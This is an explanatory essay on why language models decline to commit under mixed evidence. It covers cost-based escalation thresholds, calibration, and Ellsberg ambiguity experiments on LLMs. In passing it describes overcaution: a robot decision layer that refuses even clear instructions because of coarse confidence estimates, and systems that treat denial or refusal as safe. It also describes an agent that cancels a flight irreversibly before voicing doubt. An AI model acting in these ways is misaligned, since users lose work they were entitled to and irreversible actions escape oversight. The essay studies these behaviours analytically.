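# Ambiguity aversion in language models: why models decline to commit when evidence is mixed, and what this does to agents' decisions

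## What does it mean for a model to decline to commit, and when is that right?

When the evidence on a question is mixed, a language model may pick an answer or leave the requested choice unmade. Leaving it unmade is called non-commitment, and the tendency to do so is sometimes called ambiguity aversion, a term from economics. In the strict sense, which Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment with urns made famous, ambiguity aversion means preferring a bet with known odds to a comparable bet with unknown odds. In the loose sense, it means avoiding a choice because the evidence is mixed. A model that will not decide a doubtful insurance claim shows ambiguity aversion in the loose sense at most, and it may be right not to decide. That depends on how likely its decision is to be correct, and on the consequences of a mistake and of not deciding.

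### One claim, six responses

James Snell, a landscaper, installed an in-ground trampoline in a backyard. A girl fell from it and hurt herself, the owner sued Snell, and Snell turned to an insurer, United Specialty, whose policy covered landscaping. According to the Australian Taxation Office's account of the case, the insurer resisted, arguing that installing a trampoline is not landscaping. The policy did not define the word, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Should Artificial Intelligence Supply Plain Meaning?* The claim is therefore a borderline request, one that the written rules do not clearly approve or deny.

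Suppose the insurer had given the claim to a language model to decide. The model could

- approve it;
- deny it, because a trampoline is not landscaping;
- hedge, by setting out both readings and concluding that coverage may depend on the circumstances;
- abstain, by stating that it will not decide the claim;
- ask for a document, such as Snell's contract with the owner;
- escalate, by passing the file to a human claims handler.

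Asking a question, escalating, abstaining and hedging all leave the claim undecided, but they differ in what happens next. A question keeps the case with the model until a reply arrives, and escalation gives it to a person who knows that a decision is due. After an abstention, somebody at least knows that the claim is still open, but a reader can mistake a hedge for an answer. The theory of three-way decisions adds a third outcome, non-commitment, to yes and no. *Three-Way Decisions-Based Conflict Analysis Models (2019)* interprets non-commitment as accepting and rejecting at the same time, or as doing neither. A hedge resembles the first and an abstention the second.

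Denying a claim is a commitment, just as approving it is, though people often treat denial as the safe default for an unsure system because no money moves. Insurance rules distinguish denying a claim from needing more time to decide. Under the Kansas Insurance Department's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation*, an insurer has 15 working days from receiving proper proof of loss to accept or deny a claim. If it denies the claim because of a particular policy provision, it must do so in writing and cite the provision. If it cannot yet decide, it must tell the claimant why within the same 15 days, and write again every 45 days while the investigation stays open. The federal rule on employee benefit plans, available in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, goes further. It counts a failure to pay, as well as a denial, as an "adverse benefit determination", and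 entitles the claimant to specific reasons. A system that denies claims whenever it is unsure is therefore making decisions where it has the least basis for them, and the claimant bears the loss if they are wrong.

"Refuse" can mean turning down a claimant or turning down a task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents (models that act through software tools), counts an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as abstaining, but not silently halting halfway or carrying out the critical action while voicing doubts about it. In its example, a travel agent program cancels a customer's flight, finds no suitable replacement and then reports that the rebooking failed. Although the report sounds restrained, the program has not abstained, because it has already cancelled the flight. A model asked to decide a claim completes its task when it denies the claim,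 but a model asked to pay a claim that somebody else has already approved leaves its task undone if it withholds the payment.

### Four sources of doubt

The right response depends partly on why the model is uncertain, because more information resolves only some kinds of uncertainty.

The simplest case is a missing fact. If the file does not show when Snell installed the trampoline, the model cannot tell whether the policy was in force, and a dated invoice would settle the question. Conflicting records are usually a version of the same problem. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a file's metadata gives its version as 2024 while the official registry gives 2025, so the missing fact is which record is correct. The natural response is to ask or look up the answer.

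The insurer might want to know whether a jury would find Snell liable, but no document contains the answer because the trial has not happened. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, distinguishes outcomes that nobody can know in advance from missing facts, which make a question answerable once someone supplies them. More information would not settle whether a share will close higher ten trading days from now, whatever tools the model has. The distinction is not always sharp. Aggarwal also used questions about rain ten days ahead, and concedes that forecasts at that range have modest skill. Evidence can improve an estimate of the odds without settling the outcome, and an insurer can act sensibly on odds, as it does when it sets premiums.

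Statisticians call doubt from missing knowledge epistemic and doubt from irreducible chance aleatoric. A standard formula splits a prediction's total uncertainty into the two:

H(y | x) = E[H(y | θ, x)] + I(y; θ | x)

Here x is the case, y the answer and θ one of several candidate models that fit the training data. H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each candidate, which counts as aleatoric. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of candidate, roughly how much the candidates disagree, which counts as epistemic. A deployed language model is a single candidate, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents (2026)* points out, so the second term is zero by construction and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even where the model merely lacks a fact. A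 report of 60% confidence alone therefore doesn't show whether an invoice would help.

Unclear instructions are another source of doubt. An insurer might tell its model to settle small claims quickly without specifying how small. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, call this underspecification and distinguish two forms: the task itself may be unclear, or the user may have left out context. Their example of missing context is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. They cite an earlier finding that ambiguities of this kind affect 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries. Training a larger model on more text does not remove the problem, because the detail is missing from the user's request. The remedy is to ask the person who gave the instruction, although that person may not know the missing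 detail either.

Kirchhof and colleagues observe that the distinction between reducible and irreducible doubt is less clear once an agent can ask questions. Doubt is then reducible for as long as the agent might still ask something useful, and becomes irreducible when it stops asking. Whether doubt is irreducible therefore depends partly on the agent's own choice, and a model that reports that it "cannot know" may only have stopped asking questions.

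Snell's case belongs to none of these. Both sides knew that Snell had built a trampoline, a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, but they disagreed about whether the word "landscaping" covers such things. They litigated it as an "ordinary meaning" case, as Judge Newsom put it in a separate opinion that appears in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024). Asking the author can clear up an unclear instruction, but the insurer's account of what it meant by the policy would not have ended this dispute, because Snell had bought cover under the same words. Someone with authority has to rule. The district court ruled that the common meaning did not include installing a trampoline. The appeal court upheld the result on separate grounds, under Alabama law, and did not decide what the word means.

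Newsom suggested that language models might help judges find the ordinary meaning of a term. At best, a model's answer is useful evidence of how people use the term, but it does not give the model standing to settle what two parties agreed. Similarly, more facts about an accident do not determine whose safety should come first, because that is a question of values. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave language models moral dilemmas, adding a statistical hint only slightly changed how often most of them escalated. An insurer can prevent future disputes like Snell's by defining "landscaping" in its policies, but a definition added now would not apply to his.

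### The cost rule

Declining to commit is sometimes right, and for a simple choice, two costs determine when. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the rule for a model that must either act on its own decision or pass the case to a person.

Let p be the probability that the model's decision is right. Acting costs nothing if the decision is right and c_w if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating costs c_l, the price of the person's time, whatever the answer turns out to be. Escalation is the cheaper option when

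c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

and rearranging gives the rule: escalate when p < 1 − c_l / c_w. The right-hand side is the escalation threshold.

If a human review of a small claim costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $20, the confidence threshold for deciding without review is 1 − 5/20, or 75%.

| Probability of being right | Average cost of acting | Cost of escalating | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $8 | $5 | escalate |
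| 70% | $6 | $5 | escalate |
| 75% | $5 | $5 | either |
| 80% | $4 | $5 | act |
| 90% | $2 | $5 | act |

The model should act on a claim it is 80% likely to have right, even though one in five such claims will be wrong. It should hand over a claim at 60%, where it would still be right more often than not. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a $50 review and a $200 error also give 75%. Cheaper review raises the threshold. If a review costs $1 and an error costs $20, the model should escalate every claim it is less than 95% likely to get right. If a review costs as much as an error, the threshold falls to zero and escalation never saves money.

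Classifiers with a "reject option", which may return no label, go back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, according to *Classification with Reject Option (2025)*. Under Chow's rule, with the costs above, the insurer approves a claim when the probability that the policy covers it exceeds 75%, denies it when that probability is below 25%, and escalates in between. Both cut-offs require a decision to have a more than 75% chance of being right. If a model puts coverage at 20%, for example, a denial has an 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification (2020)* points out that applying the rule requires knowing only which of the three ranges the probability falls in. With a cut-off of 80%, a model that cannot tell 88% from 96% makes the same decision either way.

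Hedging does badly under this accounting. Whoever receives a hedged answer still has to do the review, so the insurer pays the $5. If nobody notices that the answer contains no decision, the claim goes unpaid.

### What poor calibration costs

The rule compares the model's estimate of p with a threshold, and that estimate may be inaccurate. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right about 80% of the claims to which it assigns 80% confidence.

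Suppose that a model's stated confidence is ten points too low. When its real chance of being right about a claim is 80%, it reports 70%. That is below the 75% threshold, so the claim goes to a person, which costs the insurer $5. Acting would have cost $4 on average, so the insurer loses $1. The same error sends a person every claim on which the model's real chance is between 75% and 85%. The loss rises from almost nothing at the bottom of that range to $2 at the top, where acting would have cost only $3. If the claims are spread evenly across the range, a thousand of them waste about $1,000. Claims outside the range lose nothing, because the model handles them as it would if its stated confidence were accurate.

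A model that is overconfident by ten points loses as much as one that is underconfident by ten. It acts on claims where its real chance of being right is between 65% and 75%, at an average cost of up to $7, when a review would have cost $5. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove more generally that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If cases are evenly spread, it rises with the square of the bias, because a larger bias both widens the range of affected cases and raises the loss at its far edge. Twenty points of underconfidence therefore cost about four times as much as ten. Overconfidence is probably easier to spot than underconfidence, because a wrong payment may come to light, while an unneeded review ends in a correct decision and gives nobody a reason to complain.

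Good calibration on average is not enough either, because a model also has to tell its strong cases from its weak ones. A model that is right on 78% of claims and states 78% every time is perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 75% it would act on every claim, including those it is likely to get wrong. Yet a model can get better at telling these cases apart while decisions get worse, as Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. They studied a classifier that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon, and trained a second model on six groups of signals to estimate the chance that the classifier was wrong. The second model ranked the errors slightly better than the classifier's plain confidence did (0.889 against 0.869, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But using it cost more, 0.567 units a day against 0.416, where one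 unit is the price of a review, and it sent 44% of days to review, against 31% under Chow's rule. For some decisions the threshold was an error risk of 1%, and the second model had only 1,195 examples from which to learn which cases carried that risk. The study covers one river and no language model, but the difficulty is general, because when errors are expensive the threshold sits near the end of the scale, where there are few mistakes to learn from.

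Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a compatible result for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one partway through. The excess cost of this arrangement depends on how well the small model's estimate of its own success is calibrated, and Shaikh argues that improving this estimate helps more than refining the rule that uses it.

Coarse confidence estimates can also produce a system that never acts. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) studied a decision layer for robots that chooses whether to execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. One simple way to estimate confidence is to question the model ten times and count the votes. The votes are often unanimous, and every unanimous vote translates into the same calibrated probability. If that probability is below the threshold for executing, the robot will not carry out even the clearest instruction. This happened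 with two of the six model configurations tested. On an outside benchmark, the vote-only version incurred a penalty of 0.49 per instruction, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for a version that added graded scores for ambiguity and risk. Such a robot would look excessively cautious, but the problem would be in how it measured its confidence.

### Fallible reviewers, uncertain costs and unequal errors

In its simple form, the rule makes three assumptions that don't hold in a claims department: the person who receives the case is always right, somebody knows the costs, and both kinds of error cost the same.

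If the reviewer is right only with probability q, escalating costs c_l plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors, (1 − q) × c_w. Shaikh's version of the threshold is then q − c_l / c_w. For a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the 75% threshold in the example drops to 65%. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a claim, acting costs $6 on average and escalating now costs $7, so the model should decide it alone. Yu and colleagues give a related test that leaves out the price of review. Under this test, sending a set of cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases. In their river study, that required a reviewer who was right about 93% of the time.

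Both formulas treat the reviewer's accuracy as independent of what made the model doubtful, but this is often wrong. A person can predict next month's share price no better than a model can. If the reviewer is right half the time, the threshold falls to 25%. In a choice between two options, a calibrated model can always pick one that is at least 50% likely to be right, so accuracy gives it no reason to escalate. Snell's claim is different because a senior claims handler can commit the insurer to a reading of "landscaping" and answer for it, even if the handler is no better than the model at interpreting the term. The cost rule does not account for that authority. It also depends on a settled meaning of "right". DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the correct answer as the one the human would have preferred, but when a term is contested, someone first has to decide whose preference counts.

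The cost of a review is fairly easy to calculate. *LLM Performance Predictors (2026)*, which applies a similar rule to content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. The cost of an error is harder to estimate, since a customer whose claim is wrongly denied may accept the decision or sue. If the insurer knows only that an error costs between $10 and $40, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% to 87.5%, and it is unclear whether a model that is 70% confident should decide the claim or refer it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that assuming fixed, known costs is a simplification. Reviewers' time may also be limited. Yu and colleagues show that the insurer should then review the cases with the largest expected saving, which are not necessarily the ones where the model is least sure.

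The decision to escalate changes most when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a review still costs $5 and a wrong approval $20, but a wrong denial costs $60 because the claimant appeals or leaves. Let p now be the probability that the policy covers the claim. Approving costs (1 − p) × $20 on average, which is less than a review when p is above 75%. Denying costs p × $60 on average, which is less than a review only when p is below 5/60, or about 8%. Claims between 8% and 75% should go to a person. A model that is 85% sure a claim is good should approve it, but a model that is 85% sure a claim is bad should escalate it, because a denial requires almost 92% confidence. Approvals and denials therefore need different confidence thresholds. In the river study, which assigns a loss of 100 units to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review, Yu and colleagues find that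 a forecast of safe water needs a review once the risk of error exceeds 1%, while a forecast of danger needs one only when that risk exceeds 33%.

If nobody is available to review, the model has to choose, and it should approve whenever approving has the lower expected cost. The break-even probability of coverage is the cost of a wrong approval divided by the sum of the two error costs, here 20/80, or 25%. At that point either choice costs $15 on average, so a perfect review is never worth more than $15. When wrongful denials are expensive and there are no reviewers, an unsure insurer should therefore approve many claims that it thinks are probably not covered, rather than deny whenever it is in doubt.

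Doctors face the same calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient who may have tuberculosis, and surveys suggest that they make something like the same mistake. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. The probability of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile is mostly around 2% to 3% when calculated from the harms and benefits, but most physicians, when asked, put it somewhere between 20% and 50%. One explanation in the review is that clinicians count harm they cause by treating as worse than harm they allow by not treating. In that case, they are doing what an insurer does when it regards a denial as no decision. They may also overestimate how dangerous the treatment is.

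The same review shows when asking for one more document is worthwhile. A test is useful only if its result could change what the doctor does. The doctor can skip it if the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result would leave the patient below the threshold for treatment, or so likely that even a negative result would leave the patient above it. For hospital inpatients with HIV in stable condition, the threshold was a probability of about 80%, and a test was worth doing at any probability between 8% and 97%. Likewise, if the model puts the probability of coverage at 98% and the least favourable invoice would only lower it to 85%, it should approve the claim without asking for the invoice.

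Derner's robot study assigns penalties to unneeded questions and refusals as well as to wrong actions. Asking about a clear instruction has a penalty of 1, refusing a clear instruction 4, executing an ambiguous one 5, and executing an unsafe one 20. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute it if the probability that it is clear exceeds 5/6 and otherwise ask, and refusing is never the best choice. When the doubt is whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it if the probability that it is clear is above 18/19, refuse if it is below 2/5, and ask in between. Derner describes these penalties as a preference rather than an estimate, and an operator who minded questions more, or refusals less, would get a robot that behaves differently on the same evidence.

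## Do language models avoid unknown odds as people do?

The cost rule requires a single estimate of the chance that a decision is right, but sometimes the evidence supports only a range. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a set of bets that isolates how people choose in that situation, and researchers have since given the same bets to language models. Most of the models tested pick the known odds almost every time, more consistently than people do. This looks like ambiguity aversion in the strict sense, but the models could also be habitually breaking ties in favour of the known odds, and researchers cannot tell which from the experiments so far.

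### Ellsberg's urns

The version in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) has two urns of 100 balls each. Urn 1 contains 50 black and 50 white balls. Urn 2 contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. People bet on a colour and win €100 if they draw a ball of that colour. Many prefer to draw from Urn 1 whichever colour they bet on.

Suppose such a person assigns probability b to drawing a black ball from Urn 2. Preferring Urn 1 for the bet on black means that b is less than 1/2. Preferring Urn 1 for the bet on white means that 1 − b is less than 1/2, so b is more than 1/2, and no probability can satisfy both conditions.

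Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, use Ellsberg's other version, which has a single urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between winning $100 on red and winning $100 on yellow. They then choose between winning $100 on red or black and winning $100 on yellow or black. In the human data the paper cites, 59.78% took red in the first choice and 71.51% took yellow or black in the second. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% must have made both of these choices.

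Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow, and let U be the utility of winning $100, with the utility of winning nothing set at zero. Then:

- preferring red to yellow means rU > yU, so r > y;
- preferring yellow or black to red or black means (y + b)U > (r + b)U, so y > r.

The two results contradict each other. Risk aversion doesn't help explain the choices, because every bet has the same two prizes and the utility function U cancels out.

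Not everybody chooses this way. A review of 39 experiments, cited in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space*, found that a median of 59% of people were ambiguity-averse. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided a budget among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. Subjects could remove the ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two uncertain assets. They showed mild ambiguity aversion on average, but they differed widely. A model with a term for ambiguity fitted 43% of them better, while 45% chose more as if they had a single probability for each outcome.

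Some of the aversion may come from suspicion that whoever offers a bet on an urn knows what is in it. Chen argues in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that people may be sensibly avoiding bets in which the other party knows more than they do. When Chen's experiment removed that disadvantage but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet.

### Judging each bet by its worst case

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule under which both of the usual choices make sense. Maxmin expected utility replaces the single probability with a set of plausible ones, and judges each bet by whichever member of the set is worst for it:

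V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], taken over every p in C

Here f is the bet, C is the set of plausible probabilities, u(f) is the utility of the payoff, and E_p is the average under the probability p. The agent picks the bet with the highest V. If it considers every mix of black and yellow possible and values money in proportion to the amount, the single-urn bets have the following values.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case | Value of a $100 prize |
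|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | $33 |
| Yellow | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | $0 |
| Red or black | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | $33 |
| Yellow or black | 2/3 | 2/3 | $67 |

The agent bets on red rather than yellow, and then on yellow or black rather than red or black, as most people do. No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences, so the agent uses different probabilities for different bets. It evaluates the bet on yellow as if the urn held no yellow balls, and the bet on red or black as if the urn held no black ones, even though the urn can't lack both colors.

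Ambiguity aversion is milder when the agent considers a narrower set of probabilities. In the two-urn version, an agent that thinks Urn 2 holds between 40 and 60 black balls values either bet on that urn at €40 and a bet on Urn 1 at €50, so it would pay up to €10 to draw from Urn 1 instead.

Several later rules are less pessimistic than always assuming the worst. Alpha-maxmin takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If the worst case has weight w and Urn 2 could contain any mix, a bet on Urn 2 is worth €100 × (1 − w). When w is 1/2, that equals the value of a bet on Urn 1. Dembo and colleagues found that the w that best fitted their subjects was usually just above 1/2. *A Generalized Probability Framework to Model Economic Agents' Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes another variant, which adds a penalty term for each probability so that a far-fetched worst case counts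 for less.

### Models and the known urn

Nobandegani and colleagues gave the single-urn bets to a 2023 version of GPT-4. It chose red, and then yellow or black. It explained the first choice with something close to maxmin reasoning, saying that red guaranteed a 1/3 chance of winning, whereas in the worst case the urn held no yellow balls. It explained the second by saying that yellow or black had the higher chance of winning, which was a mistake because the chance for red or black could be anything from 1/3 to 1. On another classic set of bets, in which all the odds were known, GPT-4 calculated expected values and chose consistently. It also chose consistently on Ellsberg's bets once the researchers gave it the general principle that adding the same winning event to both options should not change the choice.

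Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran the two-urn bets 100 times on each of four models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each run covered both colours, and in all 400 runs the model chose the urn with known odds both times, as people commonly do. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on ambiguity. The researchers tested small open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B), running some both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a typical prompt, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio, and drawing red from either paid $30. The researchers varied the prize and shuffled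 the order of the two options. They measured ambiguity aversion as the share of trials in which the model picked the urn with the known ratio, so a model with no preference would score about 50%.

Most of the models scored close to 100%, which Tak and colleagues describe as far above typical human levels. Olmo3-7B without thinking scored near 50%, mostly because it followed the order in which the options appeared. A score near 50% can therefore reflect the order of the options rather than neutrality about ambiguity.

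People tend to avoid ambiguity more as the stakes rise. A model that already chooses the known urn nearly every time can hardly avoid ambiguity more, and in this experiment the size of the prize mattered mainly in combination with an induced emotion. Sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity, so the researchers tried to induce it in the models in two ways. Instructing the models to pretend to be sad slightly increased Qwen3-4B's preference for the known urn, the opposite of the human effect. Adding a vector associated with sadness to the models' internal activations reduced the preference in Qwen3-4B, most of all at high stakes, and also in the thinking version of Olmo3-7B, while Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic. None of these treatments changed the bets, so something other than expected value must have influenced the models' choices.

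### Aversion or tie-breaking?

Choosing the known urn does not lower the expected payoff in any of these experiments. If the unspecified ratio is as likely to favour red as black, both urns in the $30 prompt offer a 50% chance of winning and an expected $15. A model that chooses only by expected value has no reason to prefer either urn, and might pick the known one simply because its description is more complete.

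A score near 100% does not show how strong the preference is. Tak and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs the word it rates most probable. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that choices made without randomness show only how a model ranks the options, not how much it prefers one to another. A slight preference for the known urn would therefore produce the same score as a strong one. Bini and colleagues sampled with some randomness, so their 400 identical answers suggest a stronger preference, but a model with no preference could also give them if it consistently broke ties in the same direction.

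Irrelevant details also influence models' choices most when the options are nearly tied. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with known risks. Moving an option to a different place in the menu, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, changed how strongly the models preferred one investment to another, but visibly changed their choices only when they were nearly indifferent. A model choosing between two urns with the same expected value is also nearly indifferent, so the wording of the prompt may be enough to change its choice.

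The prompt in Tak and colleagues' experiment had two further weaknesses. It did not allow the answer "indifferent", although the same researchers allowed it in their tests of whether models choose consistently. It also offered a bet on red only, so a model that suspected the unknown urn held few red balls would have chosen the known one even if it was not averse to ambiguity. Bini and colleagues' design rules out that explanation, because a model cannot think that both colours are scarce, but it doesn't rule out tie-breaking. Ellsberg's bets produce a contradiction only if both preferences are strict, and somebody who puts b at exactly 1/2 is indifferent between the urns and can consistently take Urn 1 both times.

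Tie-breaking is plausible given how some of these models treat known odds. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found much the same in reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reasoning models' choices correlated at between 0.86 and 1 with those of an agent that maximises its expected payoff, compared with below 0.5 for conversational models. If reasoning models treat unknown odds in the same way, a small premium on the unknown urn should be enough to make them choose it.

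### What a stronger test would look like

To help separate the explanations, an experimenter could keep the unknown urn's prize at $30 and lower the known urn's prize step by step until the model switches. Each explanation predicts a different switching point, again assuming the model values money in proportion to the amount.

| How the model decides | When it takes the known urn |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with ties going to the known urn | only at $30 or more |
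| Maxmin, with 40% to 60% red considered possible | at any prize above $24 |
| Maxmin, with any ratio considered possible | at any prize above zero |

The model should also be free to choose its colour and to say it is indifferent. Asking it only how much each bet is worth would be risky. The experiment in *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, which tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models, found that models tend to choose the gamble that is more likely to pay but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. A test of ambiguity aversion might therefore give one result when the model chooses between bets and another when it prices them.

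Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested people with a bet in which the unknown urn can never be the worse option. The player draws two balls from the same urn, putting the first one back before drawing again, and wins if the colours match. If a fraction p of the balls are red, the chance of winning is

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)²

The chance of winning with the known urn, which has 50 red and 50 blue balls, is 1/2. Any other mix gives a higher chance, such as 5/9 if a third of the balls are red, or 1 if all of them are. Someone who thought every ratio equally likely would put the chance of winning with the unknown urn at about 67%.

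Even so, 55% of the 708 people in the experiment preferred the known urn (*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, 2023 working paper). Misunderstanding does not fully explain the result, because people who correctly preferred the more uneven of two ambiguous urns still favoured the 50/50 urn as strongly as everyone else. Maxmin doesn't explain it either, because the worst case for the unknown urn is an even split, which makes the two urns equally good. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake, and not only because it might turn out badly.

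As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that gives a language model either a priced test or the two-ball bet. A model might choose the known urn in the two-ball bet because it got the arithmetic wrong, so the experiment would need a comprehension check like the one Jabarian and Lazarus used.

Helzner (2026) explains in *From Insurance to Urns* that running an urn experiment on models is not enough to test for ambiguity aversion. The study gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30 gambles. Some stated the number of balls of every colour, some gave only limits, such as at least 15 black, and some left 60 of the 90 balls an unknown mixture. Helzner fitted the models' choices with a formula in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(α × its expected utility). The parameter α measures how closely choices follow expected utility, with zero meaning random choice.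 But the formula assigns every colour a single probability, even where the prompt doesn't supply one. If a model valued gambles less because their odds were vague, the formula would have no term for this, and the effect would be mixed into the estimate of α. A test for ambiguity aversion would need a range of probabilities, or a separate term for the attitude to ambiguity, such as the weight w in alpha-maxmin.

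### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

If a model turns out to be ambiguity-averse, it is not obvious that anyone should correct it, because researchers have disagreed since 1961 about whether ambiguity aversion is irrational. *STEER* (2024), a benchmark of economic rationality in language models, lists avoiding ambiguity aversion as one element of rationality. Bini and colleagues likewise class the usual human answer as irrational.

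The case against ambiguity aversion starts from Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an event should not affect the choice between two options that have the same result whenever it happens. In the single-urn bets, a black ball loses under both options in the first choice and wins under both in the second. Anyone who prefers betting on red to betting on yellow should therefore also prefer betting on "red or black" to betting on "yellow or black".

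The principle is most persuasive when both bets depend on the same draw. Someone who bets on red and also on yellow or black wins exactly $100 whatever ball is drawn, and so does someone who bets on yellow and also on red or black. Anyone who paid an extra dollar for the known odds in each choice would therefore have wasted $2. *On rereading Savage* (2021) argues that a rational person who saw the bets together would lose the aversion, but that with separate draws it is less obvious that the aversion breaks the principle. The prompt given to GPT-4 specified separate draws.

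On Helzner's account, Ellsberg defended the usual choices as a reasonable response to poorly specified probabilities, and held that calling them a bias assumes that expected utility is the right standard. But this defense may not cover everything people do. In the two-ball bet, the unknown urn cannot have worse odds than the known one, so a person who avoids it is not guarding against a bad outcome. Similarly, *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) reports that people made Ellsberg's choice just as often in an experiment where the classical models of ambiguity aversion cannot explain it.

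The philosopher Isaac Levi instead read the choices as a sign of incomplete preferences. On this view, a person may have no ranking of the two bets, so choosing the known urn need not mean they prefer it. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that in Levi's theory two acceptable options may be incomparable rather than equally good. If two bets are equally good, adding a dollar to one should make a person prefer it, but if they are incomparable, it may not. Of all the readings, Levi's is closest to non-commitment because it describes an agent with no ranking to act on.

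Philosophers have also argued that ambiguity aversion leaves an agent open to a money pump, a series of choices in which it pays money and gets nothing in return. Adam Elga and Johan Gustafsson gave a general version of the argument in 2026, which can be illustrated with an agent that follows maxmin. Suppose that a bet on heads with a fair coin pays $100, and so does a bet on red from an urn of red and black balls. The agent thinks the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, so it values the coin bet at $50 and the urn bet at $40. It holds the coin bet with a $1 fee, which it values at $49. It will soon learn whether the coin and the ball "match" (heads with red, or tails with black), and can then swap its bet for the urn bet, which has no fee.

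If they match, the two bets win or lose together, so the chance of heads is now the unknown chance of red. If they do not match, exactly one bet wins, so the chance of heads is now the unknown chance of black. Either way, the coin bet is now as ambiguous as the urn bet. The agent will value the coin bet at $39 after the fee and swap it for the urn bet, which it values at $40. But before the news arrives, the agent values ending up with the urn bet at only $40, so it will pay another dollar if offered the chance to keep the coin bet and skip the news, which leaves it with $48. It could have kept the coin bet, worth $49, by refusing to swap.

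One reply is that Elga and Gustafsson assume the agent can rank any two options, so their argument does not apply to the incomplete preferences that Levi described. Another is that an agent that made a plan and stuck to it, whatever it learned, would keep the coin bet and pay nothing, though it would be acting against its preferences at the time. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that a full case would have to show that agents who are indifferent to ambiguity cannot be pumped in the same way, and answer broader doubts about whether being exploitable is irrational. Finally, the pump works only on an agent that will pay to avoid ambiguity, so it would not work on language models if they are merely breaking ties.

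### Choosing the known odds is still choosing

Even a strong aversion to unknown odds would not show that a model will refuse to choose. Tak and colleagues told the model to pick exactly one urn, so a model that always picked the known urn would still have a commitment rate of 100%.

In a claims department, the same aversion could make a model escalate more or less often, depending on which option has the vaguer odds. Take the insurer whose reviews cost $5 and errors cost $20, so that the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. Suppose that chance is somewhere between 70% and 90% for a particular claim. The model should decide the claim if it uses the midpoint, 80%, but escalate if it uses the worst case, 70%. If the reviewer's accuracy is also uncertain and could be as low as 60%, the worst-case expected cost of escalating is $5 plus 40% of $20, or $13, compared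 with $6 for deciding the claim. Under the maxmin rule, the model should then decide the claim itself.

Models can also decline to choose when no gamble is involved. Tak and colleagues published a transcript in which Qwen3-8B had to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, with "Indifferent" as a permitted answer. It went back and forth over interest rates, which the question had not mentioned, and answered "Indifferent". Given a choice between $20 and $30, it also concluded "Indifferent" in its written reasoning, on the grounds that an AI cannot receive money, but its final answer was $30.

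## How is non-commitment measured?

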